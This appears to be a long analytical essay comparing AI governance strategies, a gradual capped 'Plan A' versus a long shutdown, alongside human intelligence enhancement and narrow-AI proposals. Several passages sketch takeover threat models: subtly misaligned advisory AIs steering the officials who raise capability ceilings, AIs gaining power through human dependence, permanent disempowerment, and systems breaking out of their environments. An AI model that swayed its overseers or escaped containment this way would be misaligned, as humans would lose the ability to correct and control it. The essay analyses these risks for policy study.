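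A longer halt gives a covert project more time. If the 10% risk built up evenly over 11 years, it would reach about 25% over 30. But most of the risk would come late, after the project had made several years of progress, so 25% may be too low for a 30-year version of Plan A. Under a shutdown, the project would learn less from published research and would struggle to replace worn-out chips if the factories had closed. But if it succeeded, its advantage would be larger, because nobody else would have AI nearly as good.

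The supporter of dismantling thought that spies would find a large secret project more than 70% of the time, and that the other powers would then bomb it. Even a project that succeeded in secret would struggle to use its AI to build an army in a world with few robots or advanced chips. Those obstacles are real, but a 70% chance of detection is not very reassuring, given that the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for about 17 years.

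### Can AIs too weak to take over do the hard research?

Someone's choice between the two plans depends on several questions, including how well agreements hold up over time and how much useful alignment research an AI can do before it becomes too dangerous to use.

Alexander imagines that expert-level AIs could put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment, while a thousand human researchers would put in 30,000 during a 30-year halt. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, argues that the effort people put into safety matters more than the length of the delay. Lifland argues that if a deal collapsed after three years, people would have three years of research by AIs that kept improving under Plan A, while under Plan S they would have gained time but much less help.

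Supporters of a shutdown tend to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous. One supporter added that the research is not held back by a lack of the skills AIs have now or will soon have. In an exchange on LessWrong, one of Plan A's authors thought it plausible, but was not confident, that AIs could do work vital to human survival while people still controlled them. If relying on AIs for this work failed, Plan A would fall back on enhancing human intelligence.

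Counting researcher-years probably exaggerates the advantage of using AI, because people have to tell good alignment research from bad before they can rely on it. If a human expert needed a week to check each result, a thousand experts could check about 50,000 a year, even if billions of AIs were producing them. AIs could help with the checking, but then people would need a reason to trust those AIs. A better argument for Plan A is that it allows experiments on more capable models. A researcher who wants to know how training changes the aims of an expert-level AI learns more from studying such an AI than from studying a 2026 model.

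People also disagree about how hopeless current alignment methods are. The author in that exchange expected a few extra years or decades to raise the chance of success substantially, and thought that giving up Plan A would require believing a very strong version of the claim that current approaches are doomed. Many supporters of a shutdown do believe it. They expect a slow advance to go badly by default because, as one of them put it, everyone keeps "sliding off" the hard parts of the problem. If researchers are working on the wrong problem, a billion assistants might only speed up that work.

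### Who decides that the next step is safe?

Lifland accepts that the first phase of a shutdown is simpler and therefore harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, officials have to decide repeatedly whether a more capable AI would be safe. One critic said nobody yet knows how to write rules for distinguishing good safety cases (a developer's evidence that a system is safe) from bad ones. The critic thought Plan A would make sense only if governance turned out to be surprisingly good.

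Even a small rate of error adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that officials raise the ceiling 20 times and each decision has an independent 1% chance of being a fatal mistake. The chance of at least one fatal mistake is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A shutdown doesn't remove this risk, because people will face similar decisions when they resume development, but it would give them more time to prepare. Violations would also be easier to detect, since "no new models" is a much clearer limit than a ceiling that moves every few months.

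On the other hand, pausing early uses up time that could be spent on later stages. For a single leading company with only months to spare, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends accepting some risk of losing control at earlier stages to leave more time for making the final handover safe. That advice is much less persuasive under an international deal, where officials would have years to spend on each stage.

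### Could anyone govern millions of genius-level AIs?

One reader thought the whole middle of Plan A was impossible. The reader argued that once millions of AIs were as good as the best human experts, someone would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. An author asked who would do it, arguing that legal projects would be open to inspection, illegal ones would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and monitors would notice if anyone used the legal AIs for forbidden research. The reader still disagreed, saying that "a million digital von Neumanns is an apocalyptic event".

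The reply deals fairly well with secret projects but doesn't fully answer the objection. AIs could gain power without building anything in secret, because people would come to depend on their advice. In the scenario, government becomes so competent because voters and politicians rely on AI forecasters to tell them which policies will work. *Plan A by AI 2040* raises the question of how well the training of these "truthseeking AIs" would work. If some of them were subtly misaligned, they could influence the people who decide when to raise the ceiling. AIs from several companies and countries would watch one another, which should help unless their training had given them similar faults.

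If people can't safely manage AIs at the level of top experts, Plan A's fallback is for governments to stop at whatever lower level people can manage. This makes Plan A much easier to defend, as long as someone notices the problem before the AIs pass that level. It also brings Plan A closer to a shutdown, because a person who thinks today's best models are near the limit would stop almost immediately.

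### Does either plan have an exit?

Critics of a long halt say it has no exit. In the LessWrong exchange, a supporter of a shutdown replied that Plan A's exit is no better, because under either plan an international body would wait for credible evidence of safety and then decide. The supporter added that people at that time will know more about what to ask for than anyone does now. The Plan A author answered that once this body began approving more capable AI, the world would be following Plan A anyway. The author's real objection was that a research ban would slow the work that could provide the evidence.

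Both plans formally include a way to end their restrictions, so the main objection is that stopping AI development would deprive researchers of evidence from better models. That objection is strong if progress comes mainly from experiments on such models, but weak if the field first needs better theory, which people can work on with very little computing power.

The handover at the end of Plan A is also dangerous because it may be impossible to reverse. One commenter thought Plan A might be modestly better than a shutdown at preventing extinction, but would almost certainly end in permanent disempowerment, with humans surviving and AIs controlling nearly everything of value. The commenter preferred a shutdown because it would leave more chances to take that outcome seriously. Plan A would also count that outcome as a catastrophe, but argues that the decade before the handover would be long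 enough to avoid it.

### How the answers combine

Two hypothetical pessimists show how these disagreements lead to different choices. Both give Plan A a 50% chance of running its full course and a 30-year shutdown a 25% chance. They put the chance of a 30-year delay at 40% if the supply chain is dismantled. They also assume that a broken deal is equally dangerous under every plan, since Plan A would leave behind more research but also more chips.

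Cara is fairly hopeful about current methods. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if Plan A runs its course, 5% after a full 30-year delay and 60% if the deal breaks down. Dev thinks current methods are nearly hopeless, and his estimates for the same three cases are 80%, 20% and 95%. If Plan A has a 50% chance of breaking down, Cara's overall risk under it is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%. The other overall risks are calculated the same way.

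| | Cara's risk of catastrophe | Dev's risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 40% | 88% |
| 30-year shutdown | 46% | 76% |
| 30-year shutdown with chip supply dismantled | 38% | 65% |

Dev should prefer either kind of shutdown. Even if he thought a shutdown had only a 15% chance of lasting 30 years, his estimate of the risk would be about 84%, still lower than under Plan A. Cara should prefer Plan A to an ordinary shutdown, but she would narrowly favour dismantling the chip supply if governments would agree to it. Her choice depends heavily on how long she expects deals to last, while Dev's depends mostly on his view of alignment.

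Both would have to act sooner than in *AI 2040*, where the two governments have the inspection system ready in 2030 and the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought in their November 2026 update that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. On that forecast, governments that wanted Plan A would have to stop training first and build the monitoring equipment during the stop, as they would at the start of Plan S.

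## Could enhanced humans solve alignment during a halt?

A halt only gives people more time, and someone still has to solve alignment before it ends. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people as clever as today's researchers could do it, even with a lot of time. Malo Bourgon reported in MIRI's 2024 strategy update that both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would rather find ways to make people smarter and leave the problem to those people.

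### Recognising a solution

Their main worry is that researchers can't tell a good solution from a bad one. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the situation to alchemy. An alchemist who felt he had grasped how to turn lead into gold lacked the knowledge of a physicist who can actually do it, but he couldn't tell. Chemists eventually learned from their failures because those failures didn't kill everyone. Yudkowsky has guessed, in a remark quoted in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would choose a plausible idea that doesn't work, and that everyone would then die.

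Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves, so that they would still make mistakes but wouldn't be systematically overconfident in a new field. They cite Einstein as evidence that a mind can get a hard theory right with little feedback, since he worked out general relativity decades before satellite clocks showed its effects. But Einstein also spent about thirty years on a unified theory that failed, so great ability doesn't guarantee good judgement about one's own ideas.

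Ordinary people would also have trouble checking the enhanced researchers' answer. They would have to trust the researchers, perhaps because the researchers had been right about other problems whose answers later became known. Relying on AI for alignment research raises a similar problem, but enhanced humans' motives are easier to trust because their brains and emotions would be much like everyone else's. Yudkowsky and Soares still want the researchers to start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution, because a team in charge of building superintelligence could try to seize power.

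Soares also sees a practical advantage in enhancement. Regulators may struggle to decide when it is safe to resume AI development, but it is much clearer whether a method has made people more capable. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that enhanced people could help even if they never solved alignment, by writing better treaties or by advancing medicine so quickly that there was less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

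In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who works on human intelligence enhancement, aims for many people seven standard deviations above average in mental ability. That would mean an IQ of 205, since the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points. If ability follows the usual bell curve that far out, about one person in a trillion would reach that level, and probably nobody ever has. IQ tests can't measure anything close to it.

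One reason for doubt is that evolution would presumably have made people smarter already if that were easy and harmless. tsvibt replies that people now have resources that evolution lacked, such as reliable food for a brain that uses more energy. Evolution also selected for having more children, and people may value intelligence more than that. These are good reasons to think that improvement is possible, but they don't show how far it can safely go.

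### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already use one method. A fertility clinic creates several embryos, reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score for each, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain in IQ is

G = E(n) × σ

Here E(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve, and σ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings. The embryos are siblings, and The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population, so σ is smaller than the population's standard deviation by a factor of √2.

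For one commercial predictor, a score one standard deviation higher goes with mental ability about 0.45 standard deviations higher, when researchers compare siblings and correct for errors in short tests. This gives

σ = 15 × 0.45 / √2 ≈ 4.8 points

| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12 |
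| 200 | 2.75 | 13 |

*How to Make Superbabies* (2025) gives slightly lower figures, such as 6 points for ten embryos and 11.5 for 200. In both sets of figures, extra embryos soon add very little.

Real patients would gain less, because a typical cycle of treatment produces about five embryos and some never lead to a birth. Gwern calculated in *Embryo selection* that the best predictor of 2016 could add about 3 points when parents chose among ten embryos. But when he modelled the losses in two groups of real patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Predictors have improved a lot since then, but the losses remain. The health effects are also uncertain. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a clinical study of breast cancer scores, advises against using such scores alone to choose embryos routinely, partly because nobody has established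 the long-term effects on children.

A small gain in average IQ can still noticeably increase the number of exceptional people. Among a million children, about 30 would normally have an IQ above 160. If all their parents had chosen the best of ten embryos, about 140 would. That might help a research field, but almost none of the children would have an IQ near 205.

### Editing the germline

tsvibt puts most of his hope in germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose DNA contains many variants associated with high intelligence. Scientists could edit the variants into stem cells, or combine the best chromosomes from several cells. They could also select over several generations of cells in a dish, without waiting for anyone to grow up.

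Selection in a dish can go much further than choosing among embryos. A public score explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so it correlates with IQ at about a third or slightly better. If scientists raised the score by ten standard deviations, they would expect IQ to rise by about

10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 points

Part of that third may reflect differences between families rather than the direct effect of genes, in which case the gain would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that each variant adds the same amount however many others are present, which becomes implausible at extremes. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a 2023 proposal about adult editing, uses a model that predicts an IQ of about 900 for someone with every favourable variant. Its author compares this to reaching the moon by climbing a tall ladder. A gain of fifty points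 is far smaller, but a child of clever parents who gained that much could still be outside the range that geneticists have observed.

The main obstacle is giving an engineered cell the right chemical marks on its DNA. These marks help determine which genes are active, and a cell needs the right ones to develop into a healthy baby. Scientists don't fully understand what the marks should be or how to add them.

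Estimates of the time needed vary widely. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), one participant thought that between $200 million and $1 billion might make strong germline methods technically possible within 5 to 10 years. Another guessed that gains of even 20 to 30 points would take about 50 years, and expected researchers to wait until a generation with light changes had grown up healthy before attempting larger ones. A spokesman for Herasight, which sells embryo selection, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

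### Editing adult brains

The 2023 proposal to edit adults' genes attracted a lot of attention because it could enhance people who are already researchers, without the wait for a new generation. Two people who post as GeneSmith and kman developed the idea in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*. A doctor would inject tiny bubbles of fat into the bloodstream, like those in some Covid-19 vaccines, to carry instructions for a gene editor into brain cells. The editor would then change variants that lower IQ into ones that raise it. GeneSmith and kman estimate that intelligence depends on 10,000 to 24,000 variants, each of which changes IQ by about 0.2 points.

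The two expected adult editing to achieve only about a fifth of what perfect editing could achieve in an embryo:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

In the model, about half the edits succeed in an average brain cell, and each has half its normal effect because some genes matter mainly while the brain is developing. Other factors account for variants that editors can't reach, variants that are unsafe to change, and damage from mistaken edits. Even so, the model predicted a gain of more than 100 IQ points from 2,500 edits if researchers had DNA and test results from 3 million people, compared with the roughly 135,000 used for existing predictors. GeneSmith gave the pair a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years.

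Experiments were far behind the model. In an easily edited line of human cells, researchers had made 31 edits at once with one kind of editor and three with the more versatile kind. A manager of a cell-therapy laboratory replied to GeneSmith that making edits was relatively easy once the editor was inside a cell, but getting editors into cells throughout a living body was hard. The estimate of half the normal effect was also little more than a guess. Another reader thought development might account for 80% to 99% of genes' effect on adult intelligence.

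In the 2026 discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, kman called the post "very overly optimistic". He no longer thinks the method can work without big breakthroughs in editing and delivery, which he thinks are beyond a small project. He still wants a huge project to attempt them, and was starting an organisation that would spend a year mapping out ways to enhance adults. But he thinks germline engineering is much easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

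His change of mind is good evidence against counting on adult editing, since he had more reason than most people to defend it. Changing an adult's genes also may not restore the learning ability of childhood, because the adult brain has already fixed many of its connections and removed others. tsvibt's optimistic ceiling for adult editing is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A gain that large would be extremely useful, but nobody has yet shown a gain of even one point.

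### Brain implants and uploading

Implants would also work on adults. tsvibt prefers connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue over the more obvious plan of connecting a brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to write a program that would improve a brain's creative thinking. The new links could run between distant parts of one brain or between two people, and the neurons would learn to use them. Half the human brain is wiring between neurons, which suggests that long-range communication matters a lot for thought.

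Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect within one brain would probably take more than a million. If the number doubled every two years, a hundredfold increase would take about 13 years. But electrodes now kill more neurons than they record from, so surgeons can't simply insert more. Linking two people might take far fewer connections and could be feasible soon, though it may not make them much better at philosophy or mathematics than talking would.

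Uploading means scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer. Engineers could make the copy think faster, run many copies and test improvements on them, all without waiting for a child to grow up. A reader of tsvibt's overview noted that a prediction market put the chance of brain emulation by 2039 at 48%, but another reader warned that such markets are weak evidence about events more than a year away. Scientists understand some of what a neuron does in under a second, but they know much less about its slower processes, which are essential to thinking and learning.

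Uploading is also the riskiest method. A partial success could teach people how to build dangerous AI without producing a trustworthy human mind, and an inaccurate copy might have distorted values. Even a faithful copy of a kind person could be dangerous. In the discussion of Bourgon's post, one commenter worried that an uploaded mind with superhuman abilities would eventually cause a fatal accident, even if only through a physics experiment, because it would experience millions of subjective years. Another suggested uploading many different people and enhancing them slowly, so that no one became much more powerful than the rest. That would help, but someone would have to control the computers, much as under an AI treaty.

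### How long would the halt have to be?

A child born through germline engineering would need about two decades to become a researcher. Suppose a halt began in 2028 and well-funded scientists developed a safe method 5 to 10 years later. The first children would be born in about 2034 to 2039 and could start research in about 2054 to 2059. Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced researchers might then need years or decades to solve alignment. Even if that took only ten years, the halt would last 36 to 41 years.

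If agreements decay as quickly as the AI Futures Project estimates, a deal would have only about an 8% to 17% chance of lasting 40 years. If governments also dismantled the chip supply, and rebuilding it took another 10 to 20 years, the chance of a 40-year delay would be between 15% and 36%. Children born through ordinary embryo selection could start working on alignment sooner, perhaps in the late 2040s, but they would have gained only a few IQ points.

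Without a halt, human enhancement is very unlikely to arrive in time. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update said a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone substantially slowed development. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a halt must come first. If Anyone Builds It says that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that even enhanced researchers probably couldn't solve alignment quickly enough during a race.

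People could still start the biological research before a halt. One commenter on the 2024 update argued that a short or fragile pause would be much more useful if a trained group of scientists was ready when it began. The commenter was discussing uploading, but the argument is stronger for germline work because each year of preparation brings the first enhanced adults a year closer.

AI could also shorten the wait. A reader of *AI 2040* found it odd that a world could have powerful AI for ten years and make so little progress on brain science and gene editing. If AI speeds up this research, a slow advance like Plan A might produce a working method sooner than a full shutdown would. But AI can't make children grow up faster, so childhood would take up a larger share of the delay.

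### Would smarter people stop the race or speed it up?

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) begins its case for enhancement with a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the best one, so raising it would probably help. Smarter leaders of AI labs might also see the danger for themselves and stop, much as someone who understands exponential growth becomes alarmed early in an epidemic.

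Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that enhanced humans could solve alignment during a halt. When a reader of *AI 2040* asked why its shutdown branch, Plan S, leaves out human enhancement, he replied in the AI Futures Project discussion that enhancement didn't seem as important to him as others think. He listed it with lie detectors and better public understanding as one of several ways the world might become better prepared. He also worried that it might backfire. "Superbabies" might race to superintelligence and get there faster because they were smarter. Unsafe brain implants might make a million people slightly insane, and some of them might build AI in their basements.

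The reader replied that enhancement is far more powerful than the other items on the list. If everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, people probably wouldn't know superintelligence was dangerous. With IQs three standard deviations higher, the world would probably have "all sorts of options that we aren't even aware of". For instance, wiser people might delay AI for much longer, or upload a few trusted people and let them carefully improve themselves. The reader thought humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. On that view, enhancement is the main reason to want a long halt.

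Kokotajlo had been thinking of a small group of geniuses. He agreed that raising the whole world's IQ by three standard deviations would be a much bigger change, but thought it would take at least 40 years or so and was very unlikely even within 60, because most people would first have to see the earliest enhanced children grow up well. He also pointed out that many people racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI already have very high IQs. He accepted that perfectly intelligent people would understand the danger, but did not accept that somewhat smarter people would act more wisely than people do now.

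His point about timing is a strong objection to raising everyone's IQ, but it matters less for Yudkowsky and Soares, who need only enough enhanced people to do the research. His point about today's AI companies is harder to answer. The heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 extinction warning and kept building, so a lack of intelligence doesn't seem to be why they are racing. A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* added that perhaps 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the problem. Others thought the number was too high, but the point would hold even with a million such people.

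In that post, which he wrote to test his own case, tsvibt raises a more specific worry about theoretical research. Large training runs need money and data centres, but people can do theory on ordinary computers, which makes it much harder to police. Enhancement would also probably speed up theory more, because theory depends more on brilliant ideas. A long halt relies on inspectors counting chips. If enhanced people found far more efficient ways to train AI, those inspections might stop working just as the people best able to solve alignment were growing up.

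Human enhancement might also help alignment research less than it helps research on making AI more capable. Capabilities research often progresses through many people trying ideas on systems that partly work, while alignment may require a few people to understand a long chain of constraints. A few extraordinary researchers might therefore help alignment more than millions of slightly cleverer people would, which could favour very large gains in intelligence over modest ones.

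The reversal test doesn't settle these questions. It assumes that if a change in one direction would hurt, a change in the other is likely to help. But laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them. Enhancement seems most likely to help if governments have firmly stopped the race and can keep it stopped. If the race were still going, AI companies could afford to hire a large share of the cleverest people.

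### Consent, inequality and eugenics

Unlike adults who volunteer for an implant, children can't consent to changes that their parents make before birth. tsvibt acknowledges this and replies that parents could also choose variants that make the child exceptionally healthy and sane, which would make up for some of the risk. But no child consents to their genes, so the better objection is that the first children would bear the risks of an experiment meant to help everyone else. They might also grow up under pressure to work on alignment. A decent programme would have to leave them free to choose other careers, which is another reason it would need more children than the number of researchers needed.

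Rich parents would probably get the technology first. David Correia, an academic at the University of New Mexico, has warned that they could turn social power into lasting genetic advantage. Scientific American's *Can CRISPR–Cas9 Boost Intelligence?* answers that chromosomes rearrange in each generation, so genetic changes are unlikely to make social relations permanent. But wealthy families could pay for enhancement again in every generation.

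*HIA and X-risk part 2* mainly answers that everyone should have access to enhancement once the expensive early stage is over. tsvibt thinks limiting it to people of good character would be impractical and ethically fraught. Open access may be difficult to achieve, since he estimates very roughly that one promising method would cost $100,000 per genome, which comes to about $100 billion for a million children. It also limits the plan's other safeguard, which is to choose altruistic adults for an institution's alignment team, because the institution can't control how all the other enhanced people use their abilities.

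The history of eugenics is a reason for particular caution. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century under laws meant to improve the population, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 before it turned to mass murder. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* complains that many academics hear about genetic improvement, think of Hitler and stop listening. It answers that Nazi genetics was wrong, and that advocates would never do what the Nazis did anyway because it was evil. The second point is the important one, because forced sterilisation would have been just as wrong if the science had been right. Most advocates today want parents to choose freely. But a government that believed human survival depended on producing geniuses would be tempted to pressure parents, and Kokotajlo asked whether the plan to raise everyone's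 IQ would need a mandate.

Voluntary choices can also harm other people. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* notes that critics have said embryo testing reduces people to their genes and that choosing a child's sex can reinforce discrimination. Choosing for intelligence could similarly encourage contempt for people with ordinary or low ability. The law is another obstacle in many places. Munday and Savulescu's *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (2021) reports that countries including Britain, France and Australia limited embryo selection to avoiding disease, so they would have to change the law before parents could select for intelligence.

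Yudkowsky and Soares don't want this dispute to divide supporters of a halt. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes shutting down frontier AI development first and arguing afterwards about whether governments should ban enhancement or subsidise it. This makes sense for building a coalition, since a halt is worth having even if nobody is enhanced. But it has a drawback for anyone who thinks only enhanced people can solve alignment, because a ten-year argument would delay the first enhanced researchers by ten years.

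## Could narrow AI replace general AI as the way out?

A halt long enough for enhanced children to grow up would mean decades without more capable general AI. Some pessimists answer that narrow AI alone could still give people most of what they want from AI. Others hope narrow AI could help end the danger by speeding up human enhancement, the inspection of data centres or alignment research.

These two claims need different evidence, though people often merge them. If narrow AI can help cure diseases and forecast storms, a halt would mean giving up less, even if no narrow system ever contributes to alignment. The second claim requires narrow AI to do alignment work that people have so far failed to do. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is good evidence for the first claim and weak evidence for the second.

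### Where the proposals draw the line

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) thinks the worst risks come from systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once, so he would not ban general AI as such. He calls all other systems Tool AI. This category is wider than narrow AI because it includes general but passive systems, such as a capable chatbot that only answers questions, as well as autonomous but narrow ones, such as a self-driving car.

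Under his plan, developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Executives could sometimes face criminal charges. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Regulators would also license systems in tiers, and developers of the most capable ones would have to guarantee that the systems would be safe and controllable before building them. As a backstop, governments would cap the computation used to train a system at 10²⁷ operations and the computation used to run it at 10²⁰ operations a second.

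Those caps now look very generous. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the computation it allows. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, 10²⁷ operations in December 2026 achieve about as much as 23 times that number did in March 2025, when Aguirre published the essay. The other cap would allow a single system to use about 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre expected governments to adjust the numbers, and he doesn't rely on the caps alone. He wants liability first because it could take effect quickly, but he thinks that preventing large-scale harm will ultimately require licensing by strong regulators.

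In its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, build stable international institutions, and only then develop what it calls transformative AI under human control. ControlAI also set conditions on what AI systems may do, which its director, Andrea Miotti, explained in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Under these conditions, AI systems must not improve other AI systems, break out of the environment they run in, or be "unbounded". A system is bounded if its developer can say before release what it will and won't be able to do, much as an engineer knows how many cars a bridge can carry. AlphaFold passes because it can only output protein structures.

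ControlAI has since put more emphasis on banning superintelligence itself. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay ControlAI published after Anthropic announced Mythos, Leahy and Alfour want a worldwide ban on superintelligence but only regulation and monitoring of its "precursors", which include AlphaFold, computing power and agents that write software. They oppose a purely American ban on new data centres because precursors have military and economic value that other countries would keep. Their position is easier to defend in Washington than the 2024 plan, but regulators would have to recognise when an agent stopped being a precursor.

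Max Tegmark would have a regulator decide which AI systems companies may build. In 2025 he favoured binding safety standards like those for medicines. He expected market forces to produce powerful, controllable tools under such standards, including military ones. Companies could build superintelligence only if they could make it meet the standards, which may never happen. This approach doesn't require defining narrow AI in advance, but someone still has to decide what evidence would prove that a system is controllable.

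Yoshua Bengio would keep AI's general knowledge but remove its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system would take no actions of its own. People could use it for research, or to block another AI's proposed action if it seemed too likely to cause harm.

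Yudkowsky allowed much less. In his 2023 TIME article, he said he might exempt from a ban systems trained only on biology problems, without text from the internet, and "not to the level where they start talking or planning". He said he would drop this exception if it complicated the ban.

MIRI's later draft treaty is more permissive. Scher and colleagues would encourage work on specific applications, including materials science and robots for particular tasks, as long as it did not advance general abilities. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers.

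These rules give different answers for the same systems:

| System | Tool AI | ControlAI's 2024 plan | MIRI's draft | Yudkowsky's 2023 exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Exempt |
| Expert virology model | Allowed under stricter rules | Allowed if it can't help make weapons | Allowed if it doesn't advance general AI | Exempt |
| Self-driving car | Allowed | Allowed if bounded | Allowed, with an exception for large training runs | Not exempt |
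| New chatbot that takes no actions | Allowed below the caps, subject to licensing | Allowed if bounded | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Not exempt |
| Agent that improves AI | Strict liability or a ban | Banned | Banned | Not exempt |

The virology model shows that narrow AI can be dangerous. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a Californian biology laboratory, used DNA models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Those viruses can't infect people, but the same kind of tool could presumably help someone design one that can. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under closer scrutiny even if it were narrow and passive.

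An AI that could only improve other AI would also be narrow, but it might be the most dangerous tool of all. ControlAI's first condition addresses this danger. Miotti was happy for AI to transcribe a developer's meetings but did not want GPT-4 to help considerably with building GPT-5. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, well beyond the limit Miotti wanted.

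### Where specialised systems lead

The evidence for specialised systems is strongest in biology and weather. Scientists worked out the structures of roughly 200,000 proteins by experiment over several decades, while AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that a DeepMind model's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that the DeepMind model had predicted the paths of that season's storms five days ahead up to 30% better than the official American forecasts.

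General models have done better at other kinds of work. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for an American digital signature standard. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) says the work took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

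In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems together reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached a gold-medal score, working in plain English and within the contest's time limit.

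Specialised systems seem to do best when there is a large, tidy set of examples and the answer is a prediction, such as a protein's shape or a storm's position. General models do better when the task requires reading widely, writing code, and deciding what to try next. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because companies have spent far more on general models and might get more from specialised ones with the same money. Still, the pattern supports the claim that narrow AI could deliver the benefits more than the claim that it could end the danger, because medicine has plenty of prediction problems, while alignment research mostly consists of working out what to try.

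Aguirre argues that Tool AI could provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He says physics doesn't need an artificial physicist, because people who are already good at physics can use better tools. He accepts that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. For new drugs, the delay may be smaller than it sounds, because human trials take years no matter who designed the molecule.

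A halt would also leave people with the general models they already have. Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, as saying that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. Today's models are far more capable, so a halt now would sacrifice less than a halt at GPT-4 would have. But it would delay some results. Nobody could have trained Mythos under MIRI's limits, so the weakness in HAWK might still be undiscovered.

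### Can developers keep a strong system narrow?

They can if the data is narrow enough. A model trained only on protein sequences has no way to learn English or office politics. It may also be small. Aguirre says AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as many operations as GPT-4. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, as outside estimates suggest, AlphaFold took

2 × 10²⁵ / 10⁵ = 2 × 10²⁰ operations

This is one-fiftieth of the level at which MIRI's draft would require permission, so it would not have needed permission even if the estimate is ten times too low.

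Other narrow models took much more computation to train. GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. Assuming the chips ran at half capacity, that is roughly 10²² operations, the level at which permission is required. The protein model ESM3 took slightly over 10²⁴ operations in 2024, and Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, took about twice as many in 2025. Both are above MIRI's ceiling, so similar models would need special exceptions. Inspectors couldn't tell a DNA model from a chatbot by counting operations, so they would have to look at the training data, which the draft already lets them do for any run that needs approval.

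Some tasks that look narrow require broad knowledge. Aguirre observes that a fairly small system can drive a car reasonably well, but making it reliable enough for public roads takes a lot of general knowledge about the world. A driver has to understand what a police officer's wave means, or why a ball has rolled into the street. Developers who want the last few percentage points of reliability therefore have a reason to start from a general model.

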